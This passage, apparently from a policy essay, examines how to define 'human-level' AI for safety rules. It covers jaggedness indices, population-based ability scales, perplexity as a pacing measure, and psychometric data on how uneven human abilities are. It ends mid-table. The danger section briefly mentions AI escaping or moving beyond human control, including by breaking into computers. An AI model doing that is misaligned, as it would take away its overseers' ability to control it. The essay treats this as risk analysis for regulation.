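Percentiles can't show how far ahead a system is once it beats everyone in the sample. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, another paper from Google DeepMind, use *z-scores* instead. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and the reference group's average:

z = (system's score − human average) / human SD

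Morris and colleagues suggest limiting z-scores to a range such as −3 to +3, so that one hugely superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the others.

They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Test | Human average | Human SD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
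|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = +1.99) | 14.25 (z = +2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = +0.47) |

The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the system's own z-scores:

J = √[((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N]

Here z̄ is the average of the N z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 − 1.02) / 2, or about 0.49. Both z-scores are about 1.50 away from that average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's average is 1.38 and both its z-scores are 0.91 away, so its J is 0.91. With only two tests, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. The newer model is better at both tests, and its scores are more even because it improved more on the puzzles. Because J measures only unevenness, a system that was equally far above people at everything, or equally far below them, would have a J of zero.

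The example mixes reference groups. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics average as an expert one, while the puzzle average comes from a more general group. If they had used ordinary adults for both, and each model had reached the limit of +3 in mathematics, the indices would have been about 2.01 and 1.26. Both models would have looked more jagged, although neither had changed.

The tests also have ceilings. A system that answered every question correctly would have z-scores of +2.50 in mathematics and +1.57 on the puzzles, giving an index of 0.47, so even perfect performance is somewhat jagged by this measure. Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration and don't endorse these particular tests, but any real use of the index would need matching reference groups and tests with higher ceilings.

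Morris and colleagues accept the premise behind much of the criticism of human-level thresholds, which is that people's abilities are jagged too and "no single person is equally good at everything". They propose using a group's average on each task as the baseline. They add that groups are also better at some tasks than others, and that a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the group counts as smooth.

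This is a good answer to the question of which person to compare the system with, but it leaves out how much each person's ability varies from one skill to another. Ana, the invented programmer from the first section, has an index of 1.15 across her four scores, which is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, though the tests were different. Morris and colleagues don't report how people usually score on the index when they take the same tests as Gemini 3 Pro, so we can't tell whether 0.91 is high. If most people scored around 0.9, Gemini 3 Pro would be no more uneven than they are.

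### The whole world as the reference group

Educated adults, school leavers and maths contestants are all narrower groups than "humans". Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare AI with everyone alive. They give a task a level, L, according to how rare success at it is:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would succeed, and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred a level 2 task and one in a thousand a level 3 task. The scale is attractive because its levels are comparable across abilities. Level 3 in reasoning and level 3 in knowledge are equally rare, which isn't true of 80 per cent on a logic test and 80 per cent on a history test. Romero and colleagues use 18 such scales and don't merge them into one verdict.

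Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate the shares. They collected questions with known human results from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a set of public cognitive tests called ICAR. One language model rated how demanding each question was on each scale. Language models also used the question, the tested group's success rate and a description of that group to estimate what share of the world's population would get it right, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health, among other things.

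Romero and colleagues checked the method by asking five language models to predict a whole sample's success rate from the rate in one subgroup, such as men or younger people. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and correlated with the true rates at 0.92 or higher. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7.

A fair baseline is to make no adjustment. On ICAR, using the subgroup's own rate gave an average error of about 7 points, so the language models helped. But on TIMSS, the subgroups' own rates correlated at about 0.83 with the full sample's, which is better than the models' estimates did. The check was also fairly easy, because each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict. Going from a sample to the whole world is a much bigger step, and there are no true figures to compare the answers with.

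Romero and colleagues expect better models and data to improve the results, which is plausible. So far, however, they find that errors on TIMSS grow with cultural distance, and a worldwide scale has to compare people from very different cultures.

They also found that people who could handle a given level on the original scales were rarer for some abilities than for others. The base that best fitted the estimates was about 32 for the volume of material in a task and about 5 for knowledge. Roughly one person in 33,000 can therefore handle a level 3 task for volume, compared with about one in 130 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so people who could handle higher-rated tasks were hardly any rarer. Romero and colleagues propose correcting the scales accordingly. After the correction, AI systems stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

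### Where choice remains

| Scheme | Reference group | Combination rule | What counts as human-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult, described but not sampled | Equal-weight average of ten domains | 100 per cent, so every skill |
| Fourati | The same | Generalized means, averaged over p | 100 per cent |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | None across faculties | No single line, though the median and 99th percentile on all ten are landmarks |
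| Morris and colleagues | Average of adults or of experts | Average z-score, plus the index for unevenness | No line |
| Romero and colleagues | Everyone alive | None across the 18 scales | No line until someone chooses a share of humanity |

These schemes largely answer the charge that "human-level" has no content, since each gives a number or a profile with a definite meaning. But only Hendrycks and colleagues, and Fourati after them, say which number counts as human-level. The others leave whoever writes the rule to set the threshold.

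GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no weighting puts GPT-4 ahead. The totals are also fairly stable under moderate changes to the weights. If storing memories counted for 20 per cent instead of 10, and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51 instead of 57. Fourati kept the weights equal but changed the rule for combining the domain scores, which lowered GPT-5's total to 24. For a profile this uneven, the choice of rule can matter much more than the exact weights.

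Equal weights also don't give every domain equal influence. Reynolds points out that parts of a test with more varied scores have more effect on differences in the total. Mathematics, reasoning and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while speed and the two kinds of long-term memory account for none.

The schemes differ on whether a model may use tools during testing. Hendrycks and colleagues regard an internet search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, as long as the people in the sample get the same tools. They acknowledge a problem with this, which is that a history test taken with a search engine no longer measures memory. Morris and colleagues compare the model on its own with unaided people.

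The software around a model can greatly affect its test score. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the organisers' standard test software, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Whether Astra passed a threshold of 80 per cent would depend on which software the tester used.

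A list of human abilities may not suit machines. CHC theory groups abilities by how people's scores vary together. One version has 16 broad abilities, and according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They say they want to measure the mind, not the body. But they keep speed, and GPT-5's score would be 60 per cent if they left it out. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

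A deeper worry is that machine abilities may not group together as human ones do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a method related to factor analysis to the scores of 19 models on five tests. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people. Part of the reason is that later models tend to be better at everything, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that AI has a stronger general ability than people do.

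Krakauer compared shorter periods using four tests. The factor's share was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that specialised in step-by-step reasoning. The first group contained only eight models and the second only four, so the fall may be due to chance. If it is real, the way machine abilities group together can change within two years, and categories drawn from people may stop fitting machines.

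Reynolds sees a more modest use for CHC theory, as a checklist of abilities that keeps a test from covering only one familiar kind of task. Evaluators would still have to test AI systems to find out whether a machine's "reasoning" score reflects the same ability as a person's, and whether it predicts how well the machine will reason at work.

Precise definitions can also disagree with one another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compares the claim with several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim, but psychometric ones, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', did not, and neither did those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera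 Briones did the scoring alone, so others might judge some cases differently.

Whoever picks the definition can therefore decide whether an AI counts as human-level. Google DeepMind produced *Levels of AGI*, the ten faculties and the jaggedness index, and it also builds systems that these tools would measure. Aguilera Briones compares this kind of arrangement to a company writing the safety standard for its own product. The standard may be good, but a regulator adopting it would want someone else to have the power to certify results and revise the rules.

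## The view that rules should track danger, not parity with people

Even if a regulator settles how to measure human level and who measures it, a rule based on that threshold could take effect at the wrong time. Safety rules are meant to cover systems that could help someone build a weapon, speed up AI research faster than anyone can oversee it, or escape human control. Critics argue that matching people is neither necessary nor sufficient for most of these dangers. If they are right, the rule may take effect too late, or it may impose heavy duties on a system that changes very little.

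### Harm from lopsided systems

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI system can be dangerous without matching people at everything. A malicious expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs a model that is good at biology, whether or not it can also plan a week's work. The same is true of large-scale cyberattacks and of helping amateurs build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, Transformer expects the first risks to whole societies to come from systems that excel in one dangerous area and are mediocre elsewhere.

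AI research could also speed up before AI can do a researcher's whole job, as METR warned. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that engineering work holds up much of machine-learning research. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how large the gain from automating such work could be. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

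1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, research goes about nine times as fast, even though the system can't do the remaining tenth. A rule that applies only at full automation would not yet have taken effect. At that speed, AI would need to do only slightly more than half the work to double the pace of research, which is what Anthropic's 2025 policy meant by "dramatic acceleration". This calculation ignores other limits, such as a shortage of chips, so the real gains would probably be smaller. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research AI performs, which is closer to the actual worry than whether AI matches a junior researcher.

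Transformer concedes that losing control of AI does depend on AGI. That may go too far, since a system trying to escape control would need to break into computers and stick to a plan, but not to be good at everything people do. Morris and colleagues offer some support for the concession. A very jagged system may need people to get it past its weak points, which arguably makes loss of control less likely. But they also describe how unevenness can be dangerous, when a system has superhuman skill in a narrow area and too little common sense to foresee the effects of its actions. Unevenness can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which skills are missing.

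### Replacing a missing skill

AI can do a task without having the skills that people use for it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, grandmasters very likely still had better intuition about positions. Deep Blue made up for this by examining about 200 million positions a second.

By 2023 the best Go programs were far stronger than any professional, yet an American amateur beat one of them in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling its stones, a threat that a decent human player would have noticed. Anyone listing the skills needed to beat a Go champion would surely have included noticing such threats.

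Suppose an expert can find a serious security flaw in a large program by having a good sense of where to look, while a machine can find it by trying almost everything. The scores here are invented, with 50 as the adult average.

| | Reading code | Sense of where to look | Number of attempts | Persuasive writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the expert's method | 60 | 70 | 10 | – |
| Needed for exhaustive search | 60 | 20 | 95 | – |
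| System A | 75 | 35 | 99 | 20 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

System A can find the flaw by exhaustive search, although it is below average on two of the four skills. System B matches the average adult on every skill but can't find the flaw by either method. A rule that covers only systems scoring at least 50 on every skill would apply to B but not to A.

A system can do a dangerous task if it meets every requirement of at least one method for doing it. Strength on one requirement can't make up for failing another requirement of the same method. Testers may not think of the method a machine would use, which is another reason to test the whole task rather than the skills people use to do it.

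Strength in one ability can't always make up for weakness in another. A chess program can quickly try millions of moves, but a biologist's experiment may take weeks and use up materials. Morris and colleagues also say that complex attacks rarely depend on one narrow skill, since they combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. They think a system probably needs at least some memory or planning ability to have much effect, however good it is at mathematics. Dangerous systems may therefore need a broader range of abilities than the word "narrow" suggests, while still falling well short of people in many respects.

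### When people's unevenness matters

On this view, the unevenness of people's abilities hardly matters, because the requirements in the table come from the task. They would be the same if every good programmer were also a good writer. Nobody has to decide whether Ana or Ben is the typical human, or how much writing should count.

The uneven abilities of the people who use the system do matter. A would-be attacker with excellent laboratory skills but little theoretical knowledge needs a model only for the theory, while another might need it only for help with laboratory work. The same model could be very useful to one and nearly useless to the other, so some safety researchers prefer to measure *uplift*, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

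### Parity without much effect

The case against sufficiency starts from the fact that billions of people already exist. A single AI system that worked as well as an average adult, at the same speed and for the same wage, would be like one more person looking for work. It would be important because its owner could copy it, run it faster and perhaps pay far less for it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer could run "millions" of copies of a new model on the chips used to train it, and that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. One million copies at ten times human speed would do 10 million person-days of work every day. But if each task took 100 times as much computing power, the same chips would do only 100,000 person-days. A test of whether the model could do the job would give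 the same result in both cases.

Cost matters for similar reasons. If an AI used $5 of computing to do an hour of human work, switching to a method that needed 100 times as much would raise the cost to $500, more than most people earn in an hour. Ord therefore thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the workers they match. Researchers could then study the systems, or show them to political leaders, before they had transformed anything. Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI with fairly even skills might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them very quickly.

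Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* focuses on copying. A company that wants a thousand outstanding engineers has to find or train each of them, but once it has one outstanding AI engineer, it can copy that engineer's judgment and unwritten know-how. It can also copy whole teams that work well together and combine what the copies learn. Patel is only 25 per cent confident in the overall picture. It is more certain that AI workers can be copied, because a trained model is a file. But copies share weaknesses too, so a trick that defeats one Go program will defeat every copy of it.

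All this shows that parity isn't sufficient in principle. In practice, anyone with one cheap human-level system can soon have many, so the argument is strongest while such systems are expensive. A rule could account for this by adopting Grace's distinction and specifying a cost as well as a level of ability.

### Reasons to keep a comparison with people

One reason for using human-level thresholds is that legislators and voters can understand "as good as a human expert" without any training, whereas a list of the skills needed for each harmful task would be long and need frequent revision. But such shorthand can backfire. Transformer argues that because nobody agrees on what AGI is, people can easily dismiss warnings about AI as warnings about something undefined and far away.

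A better reason is that some dangers depend on how a system's abilities compare with people's. OpenAI calls for limits "relative to people" to keep people in control of the future. Whether people can control a system depends partly on whether they can understand its work and catch its mistakes. That depends on their abilities as well as the system's, so a rule that tracks this danger has to refer to people in some way.

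A team overseeing an AI can include a strong programmer and a strong planner, and can use other software to check the results. The relevant comparison is therefore still closer to the composite human than to a typical person, or to Ana, Ben or Chloe. It covers only the skills involved in oversight, so a system could be beyond human control even if it was worse than people at poetry.

### Warning of threats nobody has named

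A list of dangerous abilities can include only those somebody has thought of. Morris and colleagues argue that tracking the general floor, the level a system reaches across all skills, can help people anticipate others. As the floor rises, specialised abilities become easier to develop, and the system is more likely to have the mix of skills that a complex attack requires. They warn that a sudden spike could still surprise anyone who tracked only the floor. The idea is plausible but untested, since they present no data on how often a rising floor comes before a dangerous spike.

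*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, recommends that developers compare models by a different general measure, *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives a probability of one in eight to the word or word fragment (the "token") that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more of them as the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.7. Pachocki writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet (reproduced in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

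The record so far is mixed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was much more capable. Perplexity reflects only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well in pretraining but had overall capability scores of 127 and 149. An alarm based on perplexity alone would have missed that increase.

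In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, perplexity captures a large part of progress but misses another large part.

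Perplexity also has practical problems. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token even if its models predict the same text equally well. That is fairly easy to correct for, but deliberate manipulation may be harder to spot. Larsen, Lifland and Westover imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. They still favour a limit on perplexity if a competent outside party judges compliance.

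Even a perfect general measure would not show which danger was coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. So a general measure is better for deciding when to examine a model more closely than for deciding what safeguards it needs. Anthropic's 2025 policy used effective compute to decide when a closer examination was needed.

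The argument from unnamed threats also gives less support to human-level thresholds than it may seem to. It supports having some general measure, but that measure could be one like perplexity, which involves no comparison with people. The argument gives no reason to expect unknown dangers to arrive just as AI reaches the human average.

### Comparing AI with people at one task

Someone who wants rules to track danger can still compare AI with people at a particular task. Ord accepts that AI's uneven abilities complicate talk of "human-level" systems, but still finds it useful to ask whether the first system to outperform people at a given job will cost more or less than their wages. Morris and colleagues recommend comparing systems with expert programmers when the concern is cyberattacks. If a specialist can carry out a dangerous step, a system that matches the specialist at that step can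 too. The comparison gives a recognisable level of ability without requiring anyone to weigh a system's coding against its writing.

A system's failure to match a specialist is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose an expert succeeds at a step half the time and a system succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If failed attempts are cheap and all attempts are independent, the system's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which is higher than the expert's chance of succeeding on a single attempt. A rule that compares them therefore has to specify how many attempts the system gets and how much its user can spend.

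## How uneven ordinary people's abilities are

A human standard is easiest to apply if people who are good at one thing are also good at the rest. Psychologists have studied whether this is true for more than a century, mostly by giving the same people many different mental tests. People who do well on one test usually do better than average on the others, but a healthy adult's best and worst results are often three or more standard deviations (SDs) apart.

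### How closely abilities go together

The *positive manifold* is the finding that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and scores on all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively.

The *general factor*, or g, is at the top of Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory and summarises what scores on different tests have in common. The psychologist John Carroll put it there in 1993 after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test scores.

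*Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) analysed 97 samples, totalling 52,340 people, to see whether g also appears outside the West. In 71 of the samples, the first analysis produced a single factor. Most of the others produced several factors, but these overlapped enough to yield one general factor in a second analysis. On average, the first factor explained 45.9 per cent of the variation in scores, similar to the Western figure. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, this doesn't prove that the factor is the same everywhere, though that is the obvious explanation.

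Both sides of the dispute can cite the 46 per cent figure, because g explains far more of the variation than any other single factor but leaves more than half of it unexplained. In the simplest case, where every pair of tests correlates equally and g accounts for all of the correlation, g's share of the variation equals the correlation, which would be 0.46. If someone scores 1 SD above average on one test, the best guess for their score on another is then only 0.46 SDs above average, and that guess will often be far off.

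Broad abilities, such as reasoning or spatial skill, correlate a little more strongly. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, combined 60 articles and found an average correlation between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model. According to their technical supplement, they used estimates adjusted for measurement error, which makes test scores correlate less strongly than the underlying abilities. For example, if two abilities truly correlate at 0.6, and 80 per cent of the variation on each test reflects real differences between people, the scores will correlate at only 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.48. So the two sets of results are broadly compatible.

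The figures also depend on which abilities researchers include. In a later analysis of 87 studies, Bryan and Mayer (2021) found that abilities concerned with people, such as emotional and social intelligence, are distinct from those concerned with things, such as spatial and numerical skill. Standard intelligence tests include little that measures social or emotional ability, so they may make people's abilities look more even than tests that included social skill would.

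### Gaps within one person

Correlations of this size still allow many people to have uneven profiles. If verbal and mathematical scores each have an SD of 1 and correlate at r, the difference between a person's two scores, which psychologists call *tilt*, has an SD of √(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.5 this is 1, so about 32 per cent of people would have a gap of more than 1 SD, and about 5 per cent would have a gap of more than 2 SDs. At r = 0.7, the shares would be about 20 per cent and 1 per cent.

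The gap between someone's best and worst scores grows as they take more tests. *Implications of Psychometric Measurement for Neuropsychological Interpretation* reports that about 67 per cent of 4,371 people had a gap of at least 3 SDs across 21 measures, in line with earlier studies. A person's scores can differ widely even on tests of closely related skills. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) looked at 444 people aged 18 to 99 who had taken six tests of executive functions, including planning, mazes and word generation. The gap ranged from 0.47 SDs for the most even person to 5.20 for the least even. Some lists of human faculties treat "executive functions" as a single entry, but a single score for it can hide large differences between the skills it covers.

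Gaps are smaller between scores that each combine several tests. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale has four such index scores, each with an average of 100 and an SD of 15. Carroll, Odland and colleagues (2011), in *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population*, simulated normal adults from the correlations in the test's norming sample, the people whose results set the scale. They estimated that 49 per cent would have at least one gap of 15 points, 35 per cent a gap of 20 points and 16 per cent a gap of 25 points. They also estimated that 78 per cent would score one SD below their own average on at least one of the scale's individual tests.

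In *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*, Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002) drew the stronger conclusion that overall IQ may not adequately describe the intellectual functioning of about four-fifths of typical children. They based this on an earlier Wechsler test for children, on which 81 per cent of 873 children with IQs between 80 and 120 had at least one statistically significant difference between index scores.

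The 81 per cent is less dramatic than it sounds, because some differences between scores arise by chance. Four index scores allow six comparisons, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about a fifth of children with equal abilities in all four areas would show at least one "significant" difference. Fiorello and colleagues also report that variation common to all four indexes explained 64 per cent of the differences in IQ among children with flat profiles and only 2 per cent among the rest. But they had sorted the children by whether their scores agreed, so the scores were bound to have more in common in the first group.

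Mandolesi, Vezzani and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the rarity of differences in FSIQ in the Italian sample*, conclude that psychologists should never call a child's overall IQ uninterpretable. They cite earlier work showing that it keeps its predictive value however much the child's scores vary. That is a good reason to use an average for predicting school results, but it is less helpful for a rule about one skill, because two children with the same IQ can differ a great deal in mathematics.

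A related problem with requiring a minimum score on every test is that healthy people often score low on at least one. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* covers five tests of skills such as memory, attention and speed. By definition, 9 per cent of children score at or below the 9th percentile on any given test, but 29.1 per cent do so on at least one of the five. That share would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 per cent, if scores on the tests were unrelated, and 9 per cent if they were perfectly correlated. By this measure, children's abilities are closer to being unrelated than to being perfectly correlated.

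Adults who are strong in one area can be weak in another. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* reports results from the adult version of the same tests. Among people with exactly 12 years of schooling, 49.2 per cent scored at or below the 16th percentile on at least one test, as did 36.0 per cent of those with at least 16 years. Of the 73 people who scored 120 or more for vocabulary and reading, which puts them in roughly the top tenth, nearly one in five had at least one score that low.

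Some of this unevenness is luck. Salthouse, in *Implications of Within-Person Variability in Cognitive and Neuropsychological Functioning*, gave adults 16 tests in each of three sessions within about two weeks. A person's scores varied between sessions by about as much as average scores differ between people 15 to 25 years apart in age. Comparing someone's highest score with their lowest increases the effect of luck, because it tends to pick out a lucky result and an unlucky one. A gap of 3 SDs between scores from a single day therefore overstates the gap between the person's lasting abilities.

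### Savants and very able people

People with savant syndrome have the most uneven abilities, with one outstanding skill alongside serious difficulties elsewhere. Someone who needs help with daily life may be able to name, within seconds, the weekday for any date. Schneider named "savant systems" after people with this syndrome.

Such profiles are rare. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examined how 327 healthy adults' scores on 30 measures varied around each person's own average. Nobody's scores were abnormally lopsided, and fewer than 5 per cent of people had an unusual number of extreme scores. Most people are uneven in many small ways, with no single outstanding skill. Fourati cites research linking extreme imbalance with impaired functioning, and savants fit that description. But the link doesn't apply to the ordinary gaps in these test results, which are common in healthy people.

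It is less clear whether very able people have more uneven abilities than others. In the 1920s Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first described g, suggested that tests correlate less strongly among more able people, an idea now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, a standard based on able people would reflect especially uneven abilities.

Some support comes from *WISC-IV Technical Report 3* by Pearson, which publishes the Wechsler tests. The report found that gifted children's scores were more variable than other children's, with relatively low results on speed. Their average for working memory was about 113, less than 1 SD above the norm. However, schools often identify children as gifted because of a few very high scores, and their other scores will usually be closer to average. The same happens to anyone far from the average in either direction. If a test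 correlates with IQ at 0.5, people 3 SDs above average in IQ will score about 1.5 SDs above average on it. *Implications of Psychometric Measurement for Neuropsychological Interpretation* uses this effect to explain why it found roughly the same scatter at all levels of intelligence, contrary to earlier research.

### Meeting a standard on ten abilities at once

A simple model shows how many people would meet a standard that applies to each ability separately. It assumes that there are ten abilities, that each follows a bell curve, and that every pair is equally correlated. *Some supplementary methods for the analysis of WAIS-IV index scores* describes a similar estimate, which clinicians can use to work out what share of healthy people would have a given number of low scores.

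If the ten abilities are unrelated, the chance of being above the median on all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they correlate at 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11. Each ability is then the sum of two equally variable parts, a general part G that all ten share and a specific part S that differs for each ability. A person is above the median on an ability when G + S is above zero, which means that S is greater than −G. They are above the median on all ten when −G is smaller than all ten specific parts. Since −G and the ten specific parts are independent draws from the same bell curve, each of the eleven has a 1 in 11 chance of being the smallest.

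Other correlations and pass marks need a more general formula:

share who pass = ∫ φ(g) × [Φ((√r · g − t) / √(1 − r))]ⁿ dg

Here g is a person's general ability, r is the correlation, n is the number of abilities and t is the pass mark in standard deviations (0 for the median, 2.33 for the 99th percentile). Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, so the part in square brackets is the chance that someone with general ability g passes on one ability. Raising it to the power n gives the chance of passing on all of them. The integral averages this chance over everybody, using φ(g), the height of the bell curve at g, to weight each level of general ability by how common it is.

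| Correlation between abilities | Above the median on all ten | At or above the 99th percentile on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.7 | About 17 per cent | About 1 in 5,500 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

Under a positive manifold with correlations of 0.5, people who beat the median on everything are nearly a hundred times as common as they would be if abilities were unrelated, but they are still a small minority. The correlations that Bryan and Mayer estimated for broad abilities, 0.52 to 0.66, would put the share of such people between about 10 and 15 per cent.

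The right correlation depends on how broad the abilities are and how accurately the tests measure them. In the same model, with a correlation of 0.5, only about a quarter of people would have a gap of 3 SDs or more across 21 tests. The actual share was 67 per cent, which fits a correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, only about 1 person in 38 would beat the median on all ten tests. The gaps between the four Wechsler index scores fit a correlation closer to 0.7.

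The share of people above every median also falls as the list of abilities gets longer. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 1/(n + 1) for n abilities, which is one in six for five abilities and one in 21 for twenty. A drafter who splits the same skills into finer categories therefore makes the standard harder for people to meet.

An AI system exactly at the human median on all ten abilities would match a reference point in the scheme of Burnell and colleagues. If the abilities correlate at 0.5, the system would be better than 1 in 11 people on all ten and worse than another 1 in 11 on all ten. Compared with each of the other 9 in 11, it would be better at some abilities and worse at others. The result is similar for two people picked at random. The chance that one of them is better on all ten is 2 in 11, compared with about 1 in 500 if abilities were unrelated.

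At the same correlation, a system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would match or beat about 93 per cent of people on every one. In a sample of 1,000 people, ten would be in the top 1 per cent for each ability, but most likely nobody would be in the top 1 per cent for all ten. A person can be in the top 1 per cent *overall* with lower scores, because averaging ten scores evens out highs and lows. That requires an average only about 1.7 SDs above the norm, which is around the 96th percentile on a typical ability.

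Rules that set a percentile for every ability therefore describe a composite human. Half of all people reach the median on any one ability, but only about one in ten reaches it on all of them, and almost nobody reaches the 99th percentile on all of them. A regulator may have good reasons to choose such a standard, but it would be misleading to say that a system that reaches every median performs like a typical adult. It would also be misleading to say that a system just short of the median on one ability is below the level of ordinary people, since most of them also fall short on at least one.

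### What standard deviations hide

A gap in standard deviations is a poor measure of how much better one performance is than another. *Characterizing Performance on a Suite of English-Language NeuroUX Mobile Cognitive Tests* gives raw scores, each averaged over five attempts, for 393 American adults.

| Test | Average | SD | Lowest to highest | 2 SDs as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
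| Odd One Out | 8.4 | 0.5 | 5.2 to 9.0 | 12 per cent |
| Memory List | 19.8 | 2.3 | 12.8 to 24.0 | 23 per cent |
| Matching Pair | 305.0 | 74.5 | 110.0 to 546.0 | 49 per cent |
| Memory Matrix | 44.3 | 11.2 | 21.0 to 89.2 | 51 per cent |

Someone 2 SDs below average on Odd One Out is at about the 2nd percentile if scores follow a bell curve, but scores only one point below average. On Memory Matrix, a score 2 SDs below average is half the average score. Raw scores are also an imperfect measure, because the average on Odd One Out is so close to the highest score that an easier or harder version might spread people out differently.

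Time is a better measure because its units are the same for people and machines. On one of the tapping tests, reaction times averaged 404 milliseconds, with an SD of 96. The fastest person averaged about 254 milliseconds, 1.6 SDs faster than the mean. A program that responded in one millisecond would be about 400 times as fast as the average person but only 4.2 SDs ahead. That lead is smaller than the gap between the best and worst scores of the most uneven person in Buczylowska and Petermann's study.

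Standard deviations can therefore make differences between people look large and differences between people and machines look small. If the whole human range on a task is narrow in absolute terms, a fast-improving system may pass both the weakest and the strongest people within a short time. It then matters less whom the drafter of a human-level threshold picked as the standard, which weakens one argument against such thresholds. The choice matters more for tasks where people differ enormously, such as proving new theorems, which most adults can't do at all.

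### The general factor across AI models

Krakauer found a strong general factor among AI models, as did several larger studies. In Krakauer's data, all 15 correlations between six well-known benchmarks were positive, consistent with the positive manifold, though some were based on as few as five models.

| Analysis | Models | What the tests covered | Share of variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
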